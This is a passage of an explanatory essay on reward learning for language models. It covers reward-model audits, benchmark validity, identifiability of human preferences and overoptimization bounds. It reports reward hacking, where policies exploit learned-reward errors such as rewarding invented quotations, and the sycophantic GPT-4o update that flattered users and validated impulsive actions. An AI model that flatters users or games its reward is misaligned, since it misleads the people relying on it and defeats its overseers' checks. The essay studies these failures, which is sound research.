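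Best-of-n sampling, however, compares answers to the same prompt, and length bias remained within prompts even though the pooled correlation indicated clear success in every case. All four of the stronger reward models now preferred shorter answers to the same prompt, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the repair, but in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five reward models preferred longer answers after the repair. The quality of the selected answers on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and one reward model lost 3.6 points of accuracy on GSM8K.

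### Thirty published repairs

If these failures are possible, one would like to know whether published repairs have ruled them out. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning:

- In 5, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of these cases came to light only in the re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues.
- Another 12 measured the trained policy and found that it had improved, but did not report changes in a stated list of other spurious features. Their evidence can't separate a successful repair from a contaminated one, or rule out harmful substitution.
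- The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in true reward after training at all.

None of the 30 reported enough to establish a successful repair, and none measured the trained policy's confidence. The first group includes a repair from *One Bias After Another*, which Fein and Lamparth had published earlier. In the re-test, that repair still improved the true reward for four of the five reward models. Many of the repairs may work well, but the published results leave this open, so the review isn't evidence that most of them fail.

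The same work also includes a theorem that testers can tell the four outcomes apart if they measure the true reward and every listed spurious feature in two policies, one trained before the repair and one after. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what data to collect. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the repaired reward model through best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

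Such an audit is more demanding than running a benchmark. Testers need some measure of true reward, which is hardest to get on the tasks where people resort to learned rewards. Averages can also hide changes. If half the answers grow longer and half grow shorter, average length can stay the same. A clean result can show that the bias did not move to the features on the testers' list, such as confidence or sycophancy, but it may have moved to a feature they did not check.

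### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

A benchmark could be useful without proving anything if reward models with higher scores reliably produced better policies. The evidence that they do is mixed and varies with how developers use the reward model.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. They also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers written by the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven sets of tasks covering maths, coding, factual recall and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to which reward model to pick for best-of-n sampling.

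The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. The worst results came from reward models built on a different base model from the policy, even though both descended from Llama 3.1. Training the reward model and the policy on different kinds of prompts also made results worse.

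This is roughly what one would expect from the theorem, since a reward model's usefulness depended on the starting model and the benchmark score contained no information about that. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for good training results. They recommend applying the recipe behind a top reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the top reward model itself.

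*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) went further and had people judge the trained policies. The team took nine reward models, mostly chosen for their popularity and strong RewardBench results, and used each to pick better and worse responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models over six days.

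The best copy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine copies, all trained with well-regarded reward models, scored between 1172 and 1176, slightly below the original, although the margins of error overlap. Across the nine, the higher a reward model scored on the original RewardBench, the less people tended to like the model trained with it.

Frick and colleagues used the votes to validate a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and reported a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings. That is much better, but it comes from only nine reward models, and the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. They also computed correlations for many combinations of metrics and subject areas, and the best of many correlations tends to look stronger than it would on fresh data. They acknowledge that their results apply to one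 base model and one training method.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the human ratings better than its average accuracy did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. If that's right, a clean result in nine areas offers little assurance about the tenth, and an average score is the wrong way to summarize an audit.

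Claims of predictive power can also rest on weak evidence. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the answer that suits a particular user. They describe accuracy on it as a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. Across six reward models, the rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. With so few models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The older personalised benchmarks they compared it with did even worse.

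### Testing for weaknesses statistically

Part of the trouble with benchmark scores is that they describe one sample of comparisons. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, instead ask whether a reward model has a systematic weakness under realistic disturbances, such as typing errors in the user's question or a change in the format of the response. The method works as follows:

1. For each pair of responses, compute the reward model's confidence in the better one, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
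2. Disturb the pair and compute the confidence again.
3. Take the difference. If the disturbance has no systematic effect, drops and rises should be equally likely.
4. Flip the signs of the differences at random many times, and count how often the average drop is as large as the one observed. If this is rare, chance is an unlikely explanation.
5. Divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the differences, which gives an effect size.

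A reward model fails only if the drop in confidence is statistically significant and larger than a margin the auditor chose. Because the test measures confidence, it can detect a weakness before the weakness changes which response scores higher. Zang and colleagues run it on ten kinds of disturbance and correct for the greater chance of a false alarm across ten tests. They report that the weaknesses it measures affect language models trained on these rewards.

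This helps auditors find faults, but it does less to support a clean result. Suppose confidence drops by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives an effect size of 0.2. With 400 pairs, the test statistic is 4 and the drop is highly significant. With 25 pairs, the statistic is 1 and the drop is not significant, although the weakness is just as large. Because the test assumes there is no weakness unless the data show otherwise, a small sample makes a reward model more likely to pass. To support a claim of soundness, an auditor would have to assume instead that the weakness exceeds the margin, and require enough data to reject that assumption. Even then, the conclusion would cover only the disturbances in the test.

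### The GPT-4o release

The most public failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

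Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that tracked sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results. It relied on the results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI tested the trained model on its own responses, so the gap between audit data and trained policies doesn't quite explain what happened. But it didn't measure the feature that had changed, which was the other half of the remedy. The user trial couldn't make up for this because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like agreement. The new reward signal also favored agreement, and a test that shares a bias with the training signal will tend to give good scores to whatever that bias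 produces.

### What this means for keeping audits

This evidence would give little reason to keep audits if they consisted only of benchmark scores. A good score is a poor guide to the policy that reinforcement learning will produce, and it may make a developer overconfident about releasing a model. The better reason to audit is to find faults. A search that finds a preference for invented quotations is worthwhile, even if a clean result from the same search would have proved very little.

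But the weakness of clean audits doesn't support a claim that a learning method is solved. The 30 repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed are advances or attempted advances in reward learning, and the case for many of them rests on the kind of score that doesn't distinguish success from harm. A new method with a perfect benchmark record would have the same problem. Its developers could offer stronger tests than the ones they hope to retire, but that would mean more auditing, at least until the method had been shown to work. Or they could offer an argument that doesn't rely on test sets, such as a proof that enough human data would identify the right reward function.

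## Can human data settle which reward function is right?

Such a proof would have to start with an ideal learner, which has unlimited data of some kind and fits it perfectly. Even this learner may find several reward functions that fit equally well. In the small grid world that Michaud and colleagues studied, for example, no amount of data could distinguish the true rule from the shortcut of rewarding any view without a goal. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would rule out every alternative, and partially identifiable if the data would rule out only some of them.

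Narrowing the set of possible reward functions may be enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* treats the remaining ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question being asked, which is usually what the best policy is. If ten reward functions fit the data and share the same best policy, it doesn't matter which one the learner picks.

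### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

The same work derives what each kind of data leaves open when the supply is unlimited. These are four of its results:

| Data | What stays open | Same best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect demonstrator's choices in every situation | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |
| A noisy demonstrator's choices in every situation | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action | Yes |
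| Noisy comparisons of short clips | Rewards for impossible events | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of short clips | Always the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards | Not always |

A perfect demonstrator reveals only which actions are best. If she always drives home by the bridge, the learner can infer that the bridge is better than the tunnel, but not whether it is better by 1 point or by 1,000. A noisy demonstrator can also reveal the size of the difference. The usual model of noise, Boltzmann rationality, works like the Bradley-Terry formula in that people choose better actions more often, with odds that depend on how much better they are. Under this model, if she takes the bridge 88% of the time, it is worth about 2 points more to her than the tunnel.

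Error-free comparisons have the same weakness as perfect demonstrations. Suppose people always rank three outcomes in the order A, B, C. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Suppose also that one route leads to B for certain, while another leads to A or C with equal probability. The gamble is worth 5 on average under both sets of rewards, so B is better under the first set and the gamble is better under the second. Noisy comparisons would distinguish the two sets, because people would mistakenly rank B above A more often if the rewards for A and B were close. But this works only if people's mistakes closely follow the assumed formula.

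### When the environment changes

The "yes" entries in the table hold only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to a dry road or a wet one with equal probability, and the true reward is 4 either way. A learned reward of 1,004 for the dry road and −996 for the wet one also averages 4, so it fits a noisy demonstrator's choices just as well. If the weather changes and the dry road comes up 60% of the time, the learned average rises to 204, while the true average is still 4. Wherever the odds differ between the two environments, the learned average in the new one could be any number. This particular problem disappears if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, not on the outcome.

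Shaping also causes problems when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can always fit a noisy demonstrator perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. This gives a shaped version of her true reward, in which each action's reward already includes the value of what used to come next. If a flood closes the far end of the bridge, this reward function will still favour turning towards the bridge.

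Better data can reduce these ambiguities. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments identifies her reward function up to a constant. They also describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. A learned reward can therefore be useful even if no one has shown that it is unique.

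These results assume that the learner knows how people turn their preferences into choices. A driver might take the bridge only because she has never heard of the tunnel. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that when a model leaves out such facts, the learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences.

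### Opposite wishes behind the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer without assuming anything about how people choose. They describe a person as a reward function R plus a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wishes into behaviour, including her skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour, the policy π, when p(R) = π.

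Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner has the human's complete policy π, so it can predict what she would do in every situation. Even this doesn't rule out any reward function, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. They then build three absurd pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour. The table applies these pairs to a driver who slows down near a school.

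| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and slows down anyway |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to slow down for its own sake and succeeds |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates slowing down and always does what she hates |

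The driver's behavior also fits the sensible explanation, that she wants children to be safe and drives fairly well, and the opposite one, that she wants to hit children and is extremely bad at it. Watching her in more environments won't show which explanation is right, because the learner already has a full description of what she would do in all of them.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given pair, and show that this preference doesn't exclude the absurd ones:

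1. Take the simplest pair that fits the driver. Suppose its program is 10,000 bits long.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now outputs her behaviour.
3. Add an instruction that turns the behaviour into one of the absurd pairs, such as "give 1 for this behaviour and 0 for anything else".

Both instructions are short. If together they take 100 bits, the absurd pair needs at most 10,100 bits, so it is nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The mirror image is also about as simple as the sensible explanation, because it adds only two minus signs.

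This argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the extra instructions are short in any reasonable language. They also argue that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex is only a conjecture, but the argument doesn't need it, because a preference for simplicity would produce a tie if the sensible pair were as simple as the others.

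An agent that has to act without knowing the reward function also risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the following bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards. For any policy π that the agent might follow,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Suppose the agent chooses once between left and right, each worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, from picking an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An agent that always goes left could incur this regret. Choosing by coin toss lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1, half the maximum, and no policy can do better. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't imply that a typical learner would do this badly.

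The same argument applies to comparisons, because clicking on an answer is also behaviour. A rater who always clicks on the answer she likes less produces the same data as a sincere rater with the opposite tastes. The Bradley-Terry model rules out the first kind of rater only by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer.

### How accurate does the assumption have to be?

It is very reasonable to assume that careful drivers are trying to avoid killing people, rather than trying to kill them and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge each other's wishes and irrationality, and that these judgements often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. With a correct assumption of this kind, a learner can infer people's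 rewards from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if people really are Boltzmann-rational, a learner that assumes so will find a reward function that ranks every policy correctly.

Real people are not exactly Boltzmann-rational, however. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a grid world with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A short-sighted person looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. A learner that assumes she could see both will infer that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself did. A learner given a correct model of the person's irrationality could account for it.

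No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model grow into large errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. In that case, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because the person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data set.

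The encouraging result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further must not make them choose vanilla more often. When this condition holds, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2/c times the average gap between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. With c = 0.5 and an average gap of 0.01, the error is at most 0.04, and halving the gap halves this limit. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition, but small modelling errors led to only small reward errors in their experiments, including one that used human demonstrations from the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander.

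Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions with only slightly different parameters can represent opposite preferences. They therefore use a distance that is unaffected by shaping and scale. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and it is never more than 1.

They prove that, by this measure, no continuous model of behaviour is safe against small errors in the observed policy. Suppose option A is better than option B by only 0.01, so that people choose A 50.25% of the time. If the recorded share is half a percentage point too low, B seems better. This mistake may hardly matter when the options differ so little, but a near-even split can also come from people who choose carelessly between options that differ a great deal.

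Skalse and Abate also prove that even the smallest error in the discount factor, or in the model of how the environment works, can produce a very large error in the learned reward. An error in the assumed amount of noise does not have this effect. For example, suppose a learner assumes that a driver's discount factor is 0.90 when it is really 0.91. Shaping any reward function with a potential of 1,000 in the tunnel and 0 elsewhere adds 900 points for entering the tunnel and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.90 the later loss counts as 900, so the changes cancel and behaviour stays the same. At 0.91 the loss counts as 910, which makes the tunnel 10 points worse. The original and shaped reward functions therefore imply different behaviour for the real driver, even though the learner can't tell them apart.

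These are again worst cases. Few real preferences involve gaining 900 points and then losing 1,000, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem. But that would add the assumption that the true reward isn't among those excluded. The experiments by Hong and colleagues give some reason to think that better models of human choice will improve learned rewards, but they don't guarantee this for a new task. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should examine learned reward functions carefully, and cite the audits by Michaud, Jenner and their colleagues as examples.

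### When people disagree

The discussion so far has assumed one person with one true reward, but reward models for language models learn from many people, usually with no record of who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions.

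They prove that when all pairs of answers are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. With unlimited data, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
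|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The fitted reward ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that only 42% of people would choose A over B. More data wouldn't correct this prediction, because these are already the rewards the model would fit with unlimited data.

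B wins because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the data, A would lead B by 0.41. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the developers included and how often they compared each pair. It also depends on whether people report their preferences sincerely. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would come first.

It isn't obvious that putting B first is a mistake. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last. One way to decide would be to ask which answer does people the most good on average, but that depends on how strongly they feel. Both rows below match the rankings exactly:

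| Values of A, B, C for the 60% | Values of A, B, C for the 40% | Average value of A | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 9 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

B is better on average in the first row and A in the second, but both rows give the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. Recovery is possible in special cases, such as when the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way.

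Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a small annoyance but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Better learning can at least show that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In their data set, raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the researchers did not give the reward model these labels. In one version of the method, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness data, and 77% when it learned only from the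 harmlessness data. With both sets combined, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that something hidden was affecting the raters' choices.

The range of scores can also change which response ranks higher. The researchers tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. When the researchers scored each response by the low end of its range, the best version reduced this to 13.4%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two points lower than the ordinary model's.

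Using the low end means a response has to be acceptable by both standards, which makes sense when one of them is avoiding harm. In the example with three answers, the same rule would count against A, because 40% of people rank it last. Whether a minority should be able to block the majority's favourite is a question about fairness, and the reward model can't learn the answer from the comparisons.

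### Judgements that the data do not contain

Better reward learning could remove many errors. More varied environments can separate rules that agree in one setting, and more accurate models of human choice can keep a learner from mistaking short-sightedness for a preference. Asking people how strongly they feel could supply information that comparisons leave out. But someone still has to decide which of a person's choices count as mistakes and how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Developers make these moral decisions, even if they don't see them that way, whenever they choose a formula, a set of raters and a way of combining the raters' answers.

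An auditor needs the same judgements. An auditor who finds that a reward model ranks B above A needs a view on whether the majority should prevail before calling this an error. The search for biases by Wang and colleagues also depended on such standards. An auditor who took those standards from the training data would repeat any mistake built into them.

The limits on identifiability therefore don't show that audits will always be necessary, since neither an audit nor a learning method can supply a missing judgement. They do show that no amount of data removes the need to defend assumptions about the people who produced it, so more data alone can't make audits unnecessary. A proof that a learner will find the right reward function applies only if its assumptions about those people are true, and someone has to check them by other means.

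## If a learned reward is nearly right, is the resulting behaviour nearly right?

Even if the assumptions about people are sound, a reward function learned from limited data will usually only approximate the true one. Errors that are small on average can still cause large losses once a policy is optimized for high scores.

In an invented example, 999 responses in every 1,000 are ordinary, with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 0. The other one is bad. Its true reward is −5, but its learned reward is 5. The average error is just 0.01, and only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs contain a bad response. But best-of-n sampling picks a bad response whenever the n candidates include one:

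| Candidates (n) | Chance of picking a bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning can amplify the error further. In the ideal case, it weights each response by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. Bad responses then rise from 0.1% of the policy's output to 13% when β is 1, and to 96% when β is 0.5.

This problem doesn't show up in the learned reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that best-of-n beats a fresh response under the learned reward with probability n/(n + 1), which is 94% for 16 candidates and 99.9% for 1,000. But its regret under the true reward can grow with the square root of n.

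When a task has many steps, a few errors in the reward can change the whole course of action. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) added a bonus to three state-action pairs in each of three small random environments. The best policies under the altered rewards fell between the 12th and 19th percentiles of true return. The researchers chose the size of the bonus to produce bad policies, so the result doesn't show how often a few errors do so much damage.

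### When more data does not help

More data should shrink the errors, and in one sense it does. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a learner that knows the relevant features of every response and only has to find their weights. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, and people choose between pairs of responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The learner uses maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

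error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and C depends on how large the rewards can be. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and true reward gaps over the pairs that people compared. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

But the policy can choose responses that people rarely or never compared. Zhu and colleagues use an example with four responses, A to D, and two features to prove that this can make the policy perform poorly. Suppose one feature is an invented quotation, worth −1, and the other is a short summary, worth 0.1. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. None of them includes D.

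| Response | Invented quotation | Summary | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.10 |

C is better than B by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model people pick B 27% of the time. If they pick B in the only comparison of B and C, all the evidence about invented quotations favours rewarding them. Maximum likelihood then gives invented quotations the highest weight that the limits in the proof allow, which is about 1.36 when n is large. A policy that maximises the fitted reward picks A and loses 1 point compared with D.

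More comparisons of A and B improve the estimate of the summary's value but give no information about the quotation's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any n above 1, although their proof covers only n above 500. Yet the average error keeps shrinking as comparisons are added. With 10,000 comparisons, the mistake about the quotation produces a root-mean-square error of only 0.024, because it affects one pair in 10,000.

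The example is contrived because the critical pair gets only one comparison, however large n is. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons were between B and C, the learner would almost certainly find out that invented quotations are bad. But language allows so many kinds of response that some will have one comparison or none. Training a policy to score highly will tend to lead it to the ones whose rewards are too high by chance.

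### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism fixes the failure in this example. A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any set of weights that fits the data reasonably well, then picks the policy with the highest score.

As a rough illustration, suppose the learner subtracts from each score 3 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons that bear on the relevant feature, with C as the baseline. After 10,000 comparisons, A and B each lose about 3 points, falling to −1.54 and −1.64, because their rewards depend on the single comparison about quotations. D loses only 0.03 and ends at 0.07, so the learner picks D. With only 100 comparisons, D would lose about 0.3 and the learner would choose C instead, losing just 0.1.

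The reasoning behind the general guarantee is short:

1. With high probability, the true weights are among those considered, so no policy's cautious score exceeds its true reward.
2. The learner picks the highest cautious score, which is at least as high as the best policy's.
3. The chosen policy's true reward is therefore at least the best policy's cautious score.

The loss can't exceed the gap between the best policy's true reward and its cautious score. For D, with 10,000 comparisons, this gap is 0.03. The gap is small when the data cover the best policy well, meaning that people have compared enough responses with the relevant features. The data don't need to cover every bad response, because pessimism steers the learner away from responses whose reward is uncertain. The guarantee also holds relative to any other policy that one would be content to match.

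In practice, each assumption asks for a lot:

- **A linear reward.** People's judgements would have to add up feature by feature. For rewards that curve, Zhu and colleagues' bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and they leave open whether anyone can remove it.
- **Known features.** In a language model, these could be the internal values just before the last layer. Developers usually keep training those values, whereas the theory holds them fixed. The features must also capture what matters. If they record that a response contains a quotation but not whether it is genuine, comparisons of genuine quotations will make the learner confident about invented ones.
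- **Coverage.** People must have compared responses like the best ones, although nobody knows in advance which those are. On a hard task, the best response may be unlike anything in the data.

The exact method also doesn't run directly on neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, such as the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a developer could estimate uncertainty from how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees. The proof doesn't automatically extend to these substitutes.

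The same idea can help with best-of-n sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that ordinary best-of-n can be optimal with very good coverage and a well-chosen n, but that it exploits errors when n is large. Their pessimistic version doesn't get worse as n grows.

### Measuring how close two rewards are

Average error depends on the data and may not reflect how errors in the learned reward affect behaviour. A better measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards would be small only when optimising the learned reward is safe.

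In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC converts both reward functions to a standard form that removes potential shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of transitions, which are moves from one state to another. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.1 for a correlation of 0.98 and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

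Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the learned reward is at most

16 × K × (size of the true rewards) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K depends on how well the chosen set covers the transitions that the best policies make. If those policies make some transition ten times as often as it appears in the set, K must be at least 10. Best-of-n sampling causes the same kind of amplification, since it can make a response up to n times as common.

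The bound can be very loose. With K = 10, γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.1 and true rewards of either −1 or 1, the bound is 1,600, but returns can range only from −100 to 100, so no policy could have a regret above 200. Lowering the bound to 20 would require a correlation of about 0.999997. EPIC also uses rewards for transitions that may never happen, such as a car jumping from the bridge to a garage across town. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate for such transitions because the training data doesn't include them.

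Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the rewards instead of with the gap between the best and worst policies. A loss of 1 point is serious if those policies are only 2 points apart, however large the individual rewards are. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes shaping and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action, then rescales the rewards and measures how far apart they are. A distance of 0 means that both reward functions rank all policies the same way, as with the distance that Skalse and Abate used.

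STARC distances come with two bounds. Suppose policy Y scores at least as high as policy X under the learned reward, and someone switches from X to Y.

- **Upper bound:** the switch loses at most U × distance × range, where the range is the gap in true return between the best and worst policies.
- **Lower bound:** for at least one such pair of policies, the switch loses at least L × distance × range.

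U and L are positive constants for a given environment. For example, with U = 2, L = 0.5, a distance of 0.02 and a range of 100, no switch could lose more than 4 points and some switch would lose at least 1. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for the worst possible loss to be small. The lower bound doesn't mean that training will make the harmful switch, only that the switch would not reduce the learned reward.

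When closeness is measured by a STARC distance, a nearly right learned reward leads to nearly right behaviour, at least in the finite environments that the proofs cover. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

But computing the distance from a learned reward to the true reward requires knowing the true reward, and developers who knew it could train on it directly. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods, since a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence when models share faults, as the reward models that penalised hedging did. The distance is also hard to estimate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse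 and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The correct distance was 0, but they estimated about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

These distances are therefore most useful for studying learning methods. Researchers can test a method where they know the true reward, or try to prove that the learned reward will be within a given distance of the true one under stated assumptions.

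### When further training makes things worse

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave the classic measurements of how a policy's true reward changes as the policy exploits a learned one. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the policies' gold scores.

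The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the policy continued to optimise the smaller model's score. For best-of-n sampling, it followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 near n = 147 and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict their results up to 60,000.

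Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping training early, because it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

The fall also implies that the errors in these experiments were more harmful than independent, normally distributed noise, perhaps because they were larger or more systematic among unusual responses. If the errors were such noise and the true rewards were also normally distributed, selecting for a higher learned reward would always raise the expected true reward. With equal variances, the expected true reward would rise by half as much as the learned reward.

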